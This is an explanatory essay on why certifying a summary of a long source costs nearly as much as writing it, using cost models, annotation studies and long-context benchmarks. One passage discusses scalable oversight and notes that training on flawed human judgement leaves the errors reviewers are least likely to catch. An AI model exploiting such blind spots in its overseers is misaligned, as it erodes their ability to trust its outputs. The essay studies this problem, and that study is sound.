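# Why checking a summary is nearly as hard as writing one

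## What it means to check a summary

Checking an answer is often much less work than finding it. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in about a minute by looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. Checking a summary of a long report does not seem to be that much easier than writing one. To check it, a reader appears to need to read the report, and someone who has read the whole report could nearly have written the summary.

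Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, ordered tasks by how much work they take to check compared with how much they take to solve. Sudoku is at one end, since a solution is much easier to check than to find. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Essays are at the other end, because fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Where a summary falls in this range depends a good deal on what we mean by checking it.

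### An invented example and some terms

Suppose a public inquiry into a bridge closure publishes a report of 400 paragraphs, and someone condenses it into three statements: "inspectors found cracks in March", "the council was never warned" and "cost was the main reason for the delay". The report also records one engineer's dissent, which the summary leaves out.

The report is the source, the text that the summary condenses. Each of the three statements is a claim, which a checker can judge true or false against the source. A claim is faithful if the source supports it, even if it is false in the world. If the inquiry got its dates wrong and the inspectors found the cracks in April, "in March" is still faithful.

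The distinction between faithful and true goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their examples is a news article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. Another model called Sadiq Khan, who was named in the article, a former mayor, which the article did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as supported. Maynez and colleagues accepted outside knowledge in a summary if it was correct and made the summary better. But for a study of checking, it is more practical to require that the source support everything in the summary, because the checker then has to consult only the 400 paragraphs.

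Besides faithful claims, a reader wants coverage, which is how far a summary includes what its reader needs from the source. An omission is content that belongs in the summary but is missing from it. Most of what a summary leaves out is not an omission in this sense, because the reader doesn't need it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital summaries, counts a sentence in a patient's record as an omission if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary doesn't cover it. Comparing the two texts can show whether the summary covers a sentence, but whether that sentence is salient depends on the reader. A driver who wants to know why the bridge closed doesn't need the engineer's dissent, but a councillor deciding how far to trust the inquiry does. The example assumes that the reader is the councillor.

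A summary is sound if all its claims are faithful and it omits nothing important. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the patient's record did not support). A checker who looked only at the claims in those summaries would have missed most of the problems.

### Cost and accuracy

The advantage of checking over producing is called the generation–verification gap, or "the gap" for short. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that researchers use the term for several different things: recognizing a fact versus recalling it, checking a computation versus carrying it out, and appreciating good prose versus writing it. In all of these uses, the term is also ambiguous about what is being measured.

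We can compare checking with writing by the time or computation each takes. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, compares how long experts take to do a task with how long an expert grader takes to assess a model's attempt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the figures as 404 minutes for the work and 109 for the review, so reviewing takes a little over a quarter as long. But a grader can judge how good a piece of work is without finding every mistake in it. When the reviewer is responsible for every mistake, the time saved can disappear. In a small pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content, but their review time did not fall because they still had to verify everything.

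One can also measure accuracy: how well a person or model judges, compared with how well the same person or model writes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define this formally. Suppose every response to a prompt has a quality between 0 and 1. Let $G$ be the average quality of a single response from the model. Now let the model write $N$ responses and choose the one it thinks best, and let $V^{(N)}$ be the average quality of its choice. The model has a gap if, for some $N$,

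$$V^{(N)} - G > 0.$$

A model that chose at random would get $V^{(N)} = G$, so any surplus over $G$ must come from the model's judgement. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used much the same measure on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, mostly with $N = 2$, and called the surplus the generator–discriminator gap.

Defining the gap this way avoids directly comparing a model's score on open questions with its score on judging whether given answers are right. That comparison would be misleading because guessing alone gets half of all balanced yes-or-no questions right, and almost no open ones. A model that scores 30% on the open questions and 55% on the yes-or-no version is only five points better than guessing at judging answers. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

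The accuracy gap need not be positive. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) compared how well models picked among their own answers with how well they produced answers, and found no statistically significant advantage for picking in 54 of 56 experiments. Those models are now far out of date, and the strongest of them, including GPT-4-turbo, did show a small advantage on nearly every task. Motwani and colleagues tested two newer models on story writing and found a clear gap, which was larger for the larger model. The gap therefore varies with the task and the model, so one has to measure it separately for summaries.

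The time saved by checking a draft instead of writing one doesn't show how accurate the result is. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures taken from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand would take ninety minutes. The careful analyst reads the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The hasty one reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The hasty analyst saves eighty-four minutes, compared with the careful analyst's fifty-six, but leaves both wrong figures in the brief.

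The story-writing experiment is the opposite case. The model chose its best story by comparing every pair, which for eight stories means 28 comparisons on top of writing the stories. This takes far more computation than writing one story, but it produces a better story.

It follows that "checking is cheaper" says little until one adds how many errors the checker may miss. Lijo has a simple model of the trade. If a draft contains a flaw, and finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, the chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is

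$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa$ at five minutes, a checker finds the flaw 63% of the time after five minutes and 95% of the time after fifteen. The probability never quite reaches 100%, but a real checker eventually runs out of paragraphs to read, so the formula should not be taken too literally for long checks. It does show that the first part of the assurance can take much less time than the rest.

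### Four jobs that share a name

People say "checking" for at least four jobs, and they differ a lot in price.

Certifying a summary means establishing that it is sound. This is the most demanding kind of check, because a single failure anywhere makes the summary unsound. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe the rule that most research on faithfulness assumes. Each sentence scores 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and the summary gets the lowest of its sentences' scores. Soundness is a stricter standard, because this rule does not penalize omissions.

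A checker can stop after finding one flaw. Someone who finds a paragraph recording a warning to the council can reject the bridge summary without reading the rest of the report. Saunders and colleagues distinguish three tasks that a model or person can do: say whether an answer has any flaw, describe a particular flaw, and judge whether a flaw reported by someone else is real. They regard the last task as relatively simple and the search for a flaw as difficult. This fits the bridge case, where a checker who is given the paragraph number can confirm the warning in a moment. But an unsuccessful search doesn't certify the summary, because a checker who has read forty paragraphs without finding a warning still doesn't know whether there is one in the paragraphs left to read.

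An organisation that produces thousands of summaries may care more about its overall error rate than about any one summary. It can estimate that rate by thoroughly checking only a random sample. Lijo notes that if $k$ sampled drafts all have no errors, the error rate is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$ with 95% confidence, or about 3% for a hundred drafts. A low error rate doesn't rule out errors in a particular summary, such as the bridge summary.

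Human checkers seem to slide, without noticing, from certifying a summary to estimating something like its error rate. Zhang and colleagues had five language models score summaries from four benchmarks sentence by sentence, then compared the scores with the single label that people had given each whole summary. On two of the benchmarks, the human labels followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest one, whichever model did the scoring. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. A summary with one bad sentence in three gets 0 if the lowest score counts and 0.67 if the scores are averaged, and a tired annotator may well approve it.

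To see whether the people or the judges were right, the researchers took summaries that people had passed but in which all five judges objected to the same sentence, and had an annotator check those sentences by hand. Between 50% and 89% of them, depending on the benchmark, were real errors. The samples were small, at 10 to 28 sentences each, but they show that a summary people labeled "faithful" can still contain errors.

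Ranking two summaries commits the checker to the least. Suppose a second summary of the bridge report differed from the first only in dating the cracks to May. The checker could choose between them by reading the relevant paragraph of the report, without checking the claim about the council that appears in both, so the chosen summary may still be unsound. Motwani and colleagues use such comparisons because they consider it easier to say which of two texts is better than to score either one.

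### Why AI developers care about the gap

Much of language model training relies on judging the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. This is most useful when judging an output is easier than producing it, because people can then improve a model at tasks they could not do as well themselves.

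Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2022 post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. This was one of his main reasons for optimism about keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. He cited academic reviewing as evidence. A paper for a large machine-learning conference takes over a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is impressive, but accepting a paper is closer to ranking it than to certifying it, and reviewers who agree may have missed the same error. Leike also listed exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He left open whether reading code is easier than writing it when you can't run it.

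Wei's stronger version, the "verifier's law," holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The stories show that the judge need not be human. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on its own comparisons, and people then preferred its writing to that of the original model 70.5% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues, who worked on summaries, were more guarded, and listed "Evaluation is not always easier than generation" among the limits of their approach. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe what can go wrong when evaluation is not easier. They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can reliably tell success from failure, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on that judgement still rewards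 whatever people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

A summary mixes crisp claims, such as the month in which inspectors found the cracks, with much fuzzier ones, such as the "main reason" for a delay. If raters score summaries of a bridge report without opening it, they can mark a model down for clumsy prose but are unlikely to mark it down for leaving out the engineer.

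### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that summaries are an exception to the usual cheapness of checking has four premises.

1. To certify a summary, the checker needs the whole source. "The council was never warned" is faithful only if no paragraph among the 400 records a warning.
2. Some errors are non-local: they show only when the checker takes several distant passages, or the whole source, together. No single paragraph need contradict "cost was the main reason for the delay". The checker has to weigh the paragraphs about cost against those about every other cause.
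3. Soundness has no short certificate, that is, no extra evidence that would let a checker confirm it without redoing the work.
4. Omissions are invisible in the summary. An omitted fact, in the words of Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, "leaves no output span to verify". To miss the engineer's dissent, a checker must already have some idea of what the summary ought to contain, and forming that idea was the writer's job.

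Certifying a summary takes nearly as much work as writing one, and a checker who does much less work will be less accurate.

A sceptic can dispute each of these. A good search tool might find the few paragraphs relevant to the council, so the checker needn't read the rest. Non-local errors might be rare compared with wrong names and dates. A writer could cite paragraph numbers for every claim, though it is unclear how far those would serve as a certificate. If a list of the points any inquiry summary must cover were drawn up beforehand, a missing dissent would show up as a blank entry.

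The step from the premises to the conclusion can also be disputed, because it assumes that reading and selecting make up most of a summarizer's work. Checking would still save time for someone who reads quickly and writes slowly, even if all four premises were true. The conclusion is also limited to certifying a summary. A person who just wants to know which of two summaries is better, or whether a reported flaw is real, may still find out with little effort.

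## The checker has to read the source

The first premise is that a checker must read the whole source to certify a summary. If so, checking a summary instead of writing one can save only the work that comes after reading, which may be a small part of the total when the source is long.

### A simple cost model

Someone who summarizes a text reads it and then writes. Someone who checks another person's summary reads the same text and then goes through the summary. Let $R$ be the time it takes to read the source. Let $W$ be the time it takes to write a summary after reading the source, and $V$ the time it takes to check one after reading the source. Writing takes $R + W$ and checking takes $R + V$, so as a fraction of writing, checking takes

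$$\frac{R + V}{R + W}.$$

Suppose the bridge report takes five hours to read, the summary takes thirty minutes to write, and someone who already knows the report can check the summary in ten minutes. Checking the summary is three times as fast as writing it, but with reading included, the checker needs 310 minutes and the writer needs 330, so the checker takes 94% as long. Even if going through the summary took no time, the checker would take 91% as long, because checking saves at most $W$. As $R$ grows relative to $W$ and $V$, the ratio of the checker's total time to the writer's approaches 1.

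Checking looks much better when one reading serves several summaries. With $n$ summaries of the same source, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{R + nV}{R + nW},$$

which falls towards $V/W$ as $n$ grows. Twenty summaries of the bridge report would take 500 minutes to check and 900 to write, or 56% as long, and with enough summaries the figure would get close to a third. Someone who already knows the source is in the same position from the start. The chair of the inquiry could check a summary of her own report in ten minutes.

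In the model, the writer and the checker read in the same way, which may overstate the checker's work. A checker who only wants to know whether three claims are faithful can skim unrelated paragraphs, but one who is also looking for omissions has to decide whether each paragraph matters, just as the writer did. The model also leaves out accuracy. $V$ is the time the checker chooses to spend, and a checker who spends less will miss more.

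### Fifteen summaries of one story

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, designed their project around the effort of reading. They hired freelancers and students to summarize science-fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words. Four writers read each story, and each wrote five summaries, one of the plot and four that answered particular questions about the story. Each writer then reviewed the other three writers' fifteen summaries, marking typos and factual errors, ranking the three answers to each question and writing feedback on every answer. The researchers used the writers as reviewers because they thought nobody could tell whether an answer was good and faithful without having read the entire story, which the writers had already done.

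Reading a story took 20–40 minutes. Writers reported that the five summaries took 40–120 minutes, including the reading, and that reviewing fifteen took 20–30 minutes. At the midpoints, $R$ is 30 minutes, $W$ is 10 (80 minutes less the reading, divided by five) and $V$ is about 1.7 (25 minutes divided by fifteen). For one summary and for fifteen, the fractions are

$$\frac{30 + 1.7}{30 + 10} \approx 0.79 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{30 + 25}{30 + 150} \approx 0.31.$$

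So a newcomer who read a story just to check one summary would need about 79% of the time it takes to write that summary. Checking fifteen summaries of the same story would take about 31% of the time needed to write them, and that share would fall towards 17% as the number of summaries grew.

These percentages are rough. Using the lower end of every range instead of the midpoint gives 89% for one summary and 50% for fifteen, and using the upper end gives 75% and 25%. The pay fits the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues later had freelancers rate fifteen summaries of a story, mostly written by models, they paid $8 for the rating and another $8 to anyone who had not yet read the story. They evidently thought reading the story was about as much work as rating all fifteen summaries.

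The writers reported their own times, which may be inaccurate. More seriously, the reviewers had answered the same questions themselves, so they had a sense of what a good answer contained. Someone who had only read the story would probably take longer to review an answer.

The reviewers were also ranking the summaries, not certifying them. The stories average about 5,200 words, so reading one in half an hour means reading about 173 words a minute. At that pace, the average summary, at 237 words, takes 82 seconds to read. The reviewers spent about 100 seconds on each summary, which leaves 18 seconds for finding errors, ranking and writing feedback. Even at the fastest reading speed they reported, only about 45 seconds would be left. That may be enough to rank summaries (a reviewer agreed with the combined ranking on 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%), but it is hardly enough to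 look up each claim in the story.

If certifying took five minutes per summary, the figures would rise to 88% for one summary and 58% for fifteen. At ten minutes, checking would save no time, no matter how many summaries were checked after a single reading of the source.

### Judging a book summary without reading the book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, timed both jobs on much shorter texts. They were training a version of GPT-3 to summarize books, partly on summaries people wrote and partly on people's choices between two summaries. Comparing two summaries was about twice as fast as writing one if they left out reading time, but only about 40% faster if they included it.

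For passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), they estimated 2.5 minutes for reading, 4 for writing a summary and 1.5 for comparing summaries. By these estimates, when three comparisons shared one reading, each took 2.3 minutes including its share of the reading, while reading a passage and summarizing it took 6.5. Comparing was therefore nearly three times as fast, and in practice it was slightly faster still.

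Writers could in principle also use one reading of the source for several summaries. Wu and colleagues tried asking people for multiple summaries of the same passage, but gave up because the results were too similar. In the story project, each writer answered five different questions, so the summaries were useful. Without something like those questions, reusing a reading helps checkers more than writers, because there is little use for fifteen summaries by one person that all say the same thing.

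For whole books, the same researchers found that people took over twelve hours on average to read the book and a little over one hour to write the summary. They gave no separate time for checking, but a checker who had to read the book would need about 92% as much time as the writer, even if the checking itself took no time.

| Source | Reading ($R$) | Writing one summary ($W$) | Checking or comparing ($V$) | One check as a share of writing | Limit with a shared reading |
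|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, about 600 tokens | 2.5 min | 4 min | 1.5 min | 62% | 38% |
| Short story, about 5,200 words | 30 min | 10 min | 1.7 min | 79% | 17% |
| Whole book | over 12 hours | over 1 hour | no figure | about 92% or more | no figure |

The rows come from different people doing somewhat different jobs, so they are only roughly comparable. But the trend is what one would expect. Books are far longer than stories, but their summaries are not proportionally longer, so reading takes up a larger share of the work for books.

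Twelve hours per judgement was too long for training, so Wu and colleagues arranged the task to avoid having anyone read a whole book. They cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one in at most 128 tokens. The model then summarized these summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and repeated this with the new summaries until only one was left, usually after three rounds. At every level, the person judging a summary compared it only with the text it condensed, which above the lowest level was a set of summaries a few pages long at most. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book.

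The judge at each level therefore has to take the summaries from the level below as correct. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. Only the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, and the model summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A person who saw only that passage would have little reason to object, and the judge at the next level would read the proposal as part of the source. Similarly, if the summary of an early passage leaves out a detail that solves the mystery at the end, no judge at a higher level can notice the omission.

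People rated the finished book summaries clearly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. To score the finished summaries, they had two people read each of forty books from beginning to end.

The researchers considered letting judges consult the original text when the summaries looked contradictory or confusing. They thought this might have reduced the errors, but it would have made the judges' work harder, and their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once. It would also have helped only with errors that look odd, which a marriage proposal in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* does not. The levels of summaries do make it easier to confirm a reported flaw, since one can often trace an isolated fact down through them to the passage it came from.

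Breaking up the book also doesn't reduce the total reading needed to certify a summary. Judging the summaries of all 200 passages, at four minutes each, would take over thirteen hours, about as long as reading the book and writing a summary. Several people can share those hours, or one person can check a sample of the steps, but a sample only gives an error rate.

### Searching instead of reading

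A checker with a search tool may be able to verify "inspectors found cracks in March" without reading the whole source, because one paragraph can support the claim. Claims that rest on several passages are harder to check this way. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested search on 609 news articles, with questions that each depended on two to four facts. The system cut the articles into short chunks and returned those closest in meaning to the question. It found at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it found all the chunks the question needed. The test used only 50 questions, and the models that read full articles had an advantage, because their input always included the relevant articles. Still, a checker who has found one of three relevant paragraphs may not realize that there are two more.

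Summaries rarely use the source's own words, which makes it hard to search for the passages they describe. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) matched each sentence in summaries of four novels to the chapters it described. Matching by shared vocabulary scored 22 out of 100 and matching by closeness in meaning scored 25, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches. Language models that read the entire novel, one chapter at a time, scored between 70 and 88.

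Better search can narrow this gap. *SagaScale* (2026) compared three ways of answering questions about novels that averaged more than 250,000 tokens. Giving the model the full text could beat the alternatives by a large margin, but letting the model direct its own search largely overcame the failures of a single round of retrieval. A checking model that keeps searching might do well on many claims.

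A search would have more trouble checking the claim "the council was never warned". If a search for warnings returns nothing, the report may contain none, or it may describe one in words the search didn't match, such as an engineer who "raised the matter at the March meeting". Only someone who has read all 400 paragraphs can tell which is true. Omissions are even harder to search for, because the checker doesn't know what to look for.

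### When reading is cheap

Almost everything so far concerns people, but language models read much faster, and many can now take in a whole book at once. In 2024, an Anthropic model took 11.5 seconds to start answering a question about a 100,000-token book it had not yet processed, while the human readers of whole books needed over twelve hours.

A model reads the source and writes a summary in perhaps a minute, but a person who checks that summary still has to spend the twelve hours, which is hundreds of times as long. The person saves at most an hour compared with writing the summary unaided. The physicians who had to verify everything in AI drafts were in much the same position.

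If a model also does the checking, both jobs are fast, but the ratio between them need not change. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose the model summarizes a source of 100,000 tokens in 1,000 tokens. Processing the source costs 80 cents and writing the summary costs 4 cents, for a total of 84 cents. A judge that processes the same source and the summary, then writes a 500-token verdict, costs about 83 cents. Reading accounts for most of both jobs, as it did for the books, so checking costs about 99% as much as writing.

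Prompt caching lowers the price of reading the same source again. The provider stores the model's computation on the beginning of an input and reuses it when a later input begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of errors in the use of caching, puts the price of reused input at roughly a tenth of the standard price. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges a fortieth of the standard price, or 20 cents per million tokens, though storing the source the first time costs a quarter more than ordinary input.

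With caching, the first summary in the example costs $1.04 and each check costs about 5 cents. This cuts the total bill by about a third for one check and about five sixths for ten. The summary and its checks share one reading, as the fifteen summaries did. The savings depend on how much text the inputs have in common. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured cost savings of 41% to 80% across four models, on long tasks unrelated to summaries.

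Five cents against $1.04 makes checking look about twenty times cheaper than writing, but that comparison charges the whole reading to the writer. A second summary of the same source would cost only 6 cents, because it too would reuse the stored computation. Against that, checking costs 80% as much. Once reading is nearly free, the ratio comes close to $V/W$, and nothing guarantees that $V$ is smaller than $W$. A judge that writes out 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict costs about 45 cents, more than seven times as much as the second summary. (A writer can reason at length too, which would bring the two closer again.)

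The judge can reuse the stored computation only for the part of its prompt that matches the writer's from the start, so the source has to come before the summary. System instructions come before the source, so if the judge's differ from the writer's, it has to process the source again at full price. The stored computation expires after five minutes without use, or after an hour for a higher fee. These conditions are fairly easy to plan for.

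So the first premise is weaker for models. The judge still needs the source, but processing it now takes little effort. It is still an open question whether a model that has processed 100,000 tokens can identify what they contain as well as a person who has read them.

### Whether processing a text amounts to understanding it

Current models are very good at finding passages in long inputs. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's scores on a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text. The model scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million, where the company's previous model scored 73.8%. But checking a summary takes more than locating passages, so these scores don't settle whether a model can do it well.

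A model can locate a passage and still use it poorly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models do worse as the input gets longer, even when they have retrieved everything they need. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

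*LongNovel* (2026) comes close to the judge's actual job because, unlike the earlier tests, it uses summaries. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from fiction, and the passages range from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors, such as a wrong cause or an invented event. A model receives the full passage and the summary and has to say whether the summary is faithful. The paper concluded that this was still challenging for models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models released since then may well do better. But the models tested had the complete source, so a lack of access cannot explain their mistakes.

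Models may also read unevenly. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorted the key facts of book-length texts into three levels, from main points to fine details, and asked models for summaries that answered questions about them. The models had the most trouble with the details, and their performance varied with where the facts appeared in the text.

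Hicke and colleagues found a different kind of unevenness when nine models summarized 150 novels. Given the full text, most models wrote more about the endings than people did in Wikipedia's plot summaries. The effect was modest. On a scale from 0 for the start of a novel to 1 for its end, the average sentence by GPT 5.4 referred to a point at 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the human summaries. The same model skipped fewer chapters than people did (17% against 22%). A summary may dwell on the ending because the writer thinks endings matter more, rather than because of a poor reading.

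The researchers also measured which chapter received the most attention weight as one small open model, Qwen 3.5 (9B), wrote each sentence. For *Carmilla*, a short novel, the sentence described that chapter in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the instructions. For the much longer *Rookwood*, it did so in only 25% to 33%. Results from four novels and one small model can't tell us much about the strongest systems, but they suggest one way a model could have a whole book in its input and still attend to the wrong part of it.

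There is some evidence on the other side. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gave models an entire book and a piece of criticism with a quotation removed, and asked them to supply the quotation. This often required understanding the critic's argument as well as the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5% of the time, while a human expert was right 55.0% of the time on a subset of the examples. It would be odd to say that the expert had understood the book and the model had only processed it. The distinction hardly affects how much work checking takes, as long as the judge notices when a claim departs from the source.

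A judge can also fail at this, even with a short source, when the text contradicts what it learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues found that models became much worse at backing their answers with the right lines in such cases. This matters because faithfulness is measured against the source, even if the source is wrong. If the inquiry misdated the cracks and the judge knows the real date from news reports, it might reject a claim that gives the inquiry's date or pass one that gives the real date.

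Using the same model as writer and judge raises a further problem. A second person reading a report can catch what the first missed, because people tire at different points and notice different things. A judge that reuses the writer's cached source starts from exactly the same computation. Rerunning that computation would not help, since the same model would produce essentially the same result from the same text. If that result represents the engineer's dissent poorly, the judge and the writer share the flaw, although the judge's instructions may still draw attention to the dissent. A different model might catch the error, but it would have to process the source itself.

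## Errors that no single passage shows

The second premise is that some errors are non-local, meaning that a checker can find them only by considering several distant passages, or the whole source, together. Having the whole source on a desk or in a model's input isn't enough to catch these errors if the checker looks at one passage at a time. How much this adds to the work depends on how common such errors are and how reliably people and models notice them.

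### Local and non-local errors

Suppose paragraph 31 of the bridge report gives March as the month inspectors found the cracks, but the summary gives May. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the summary against that paragraph alone, so the error is local. Non-local errors come in several forms.

A later passage can reverse a finding. According to paragraph 120, load tests found the bridge safe for lorries, and the summary repeats this. Two hundred paragraphs later, the inquiry notes that the laboratory withdrew its result because of a faulty gauge. A checker who searches for "load test" and finds paragraph 120 will mark the claim as correct.

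A summary can also merge two people who share a name. One engineer named Hall approved the repairs in 2019, and another Hall, from a different firm, wrote the dissent. Separate passages support each half of "the engineer who approved the repairs later dissented," but the claim is wrong.

False causes and wrong orders of events are hard to spot for much the same reason. If the summary blames the delay on the contractor's bankruptcy, the report may well mention both, and only someone who compares the dates will notice that the delay began four months before the bankruptcy. "The council cut the repair budget after inspectors found the cracks" is false if the council cut the budget in February, before the cracks were found. Neither the paragraph about the budget nor paragraph 31, which covers the cracks, mentions both events.

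In several of these cases, the passage that a checker is likely to find first supports the claim, whereas finding nothing would at least leave the checker uneasy. The possibility of a reversal also makes faithful claims harder to confirm. Even if the laboratory never withdrew its result, someone who has read only paragraph 120 can't know that.

### Readers of 26 new books

For *FABLES*, a study of errors in summaries of whole books, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) needed people who knew the books well. Paying people to read 120,000 tokens just to check a summary would have cost too much, so the researchers hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The 26 books were nearly all novels from 2023 or 2024, which made them less likely to be in the models' training data.

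Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 self-contained claims. The readers marked every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the book as they worked, and they gave reasons for their labels and quoted the book where possible.

After reading the book, a reader took about 11 hours to check five summaries, or 2.2 hours per summary and a little over five minutes per claim. In the earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had just read a book needed a little over an hour to write a summary of it. If both figures are typical, $V$ is about twice $W$ for books, and sharing one reading among many summaries would not make checking faster than writing.

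The comparison is rough because the books differed, and a checker working alone could skip the written reasons and quotations. Still, the reviewers of the science-fiction stories spent about 100 seconds on each summary. The biggest difference is probably that they ranked summaries, whereas Kim and colleagues asked for a verdict on every claim.

The researchers then analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims, leaving out those where the reader's reasons were unclear. Readers could refute 36.8% of them in one step. For example, one summary described a "brief affair" between two characters, though the book states outright that they are married to each other. Refuting another 50.2% took indirect reasoning. For example, one summary described two characters, Alex and Jack, bonding over their shared experiences. To see that this is wrong, a reader has to know that Jack comes from a rich family and infer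 from the little the book reveals about Alex that she does not. The remaining claims depended on subjective judgement or facts outside the book.

An error that takes indirect reasoning to detect isn't always non-local, since both steps may be on the same page. The category also includes claims that the book neither contradicts nor supports. These made up about 19% of the unfaithful claims, and they are as non-local as an error can be. One summary said that the narrator of a novel admired a rival, and the reader rejected this because no part of the book shows it.

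False causes were harder to refute than false events. Refuting them required indirect reasoning in 61% of cases, compared with 47% for false events, though there were only 36 false causes.

### What happens when a judge sees only quotations

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the readers' job. They used seven of the books, with 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. A judge that called every claim faithful would be right 90% of the time without finding a single error, so accuracy would have been a poor measure. They used F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the judge flags):

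$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A judge that flagged all 723 claims would have perfect recall but under 10% precision, giving an F1 of 0.17. A judge with 58% precision and 58% recall would catch 40 of the 69 errors and raise 29 false alarms.

| Evidence given to the judge | Judge | F1 on unfaithful claims |
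|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.17 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25 |
| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.26 |
| The whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.39 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

Without any evidence, GPT-4-Turbo did no better than if it had flagged everything. Quotations helped it about as little as a keyword search, even though people who knew the book had picked them to justify their verdicts. If a single passage could reveal most errors, the right quotation should have helped nearly as much as the whole book.

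Checking a claim against quotations from a novel is hard partly because the quotations are often full of pronouns, so a judge can't tell who did what. GPT-4-Turbo also did much worse at recognizing faithful claims when it had only the quotations. Some claims have no suitable quotation at all. One reader wrote that "an accurate citation would be the whole book" for claims about style and intent.

The two judge models that had the whole book still struggled with claims that had to be checked against several parts of it. These made up about 75% of the unfaithful claims they accepted, compared with 63% of all the unfaithful claims in the seven books. The difference is modest, and about a quarter of the errors they missed were simpler. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

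### Pointing people to the right sentences

A person might make better use of selected passages than GPT-4-Turbo did. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LONGEVAL* with summaries of science-fiction stories that were about 5,000 words long. They altered 50 short units of the summaries, mostly clauses, by changing a name or adding a negation, and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators judged the units with no help, with highlights from a program that matched each unit to sentences in the story, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

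The annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% of the time with either the program's highlights or hand-picked ones. The median time per unit was 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with the program's and 40 with the hand-picked ones. The highlights made a clear difference only at the start of a summary, where the median for the first five units was 116 seconds without highlights, 85 with the program's and 60 with the hand-picked ones.

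Krishna and colleagues think that the annotators got to know the story as they went along. This fits the model in which the reading only has to be done once. Most of the planted errors were also local, so highlights should have worked well in this test. Highlighting one sentence would probably help even less when a summary merges two characters into one.

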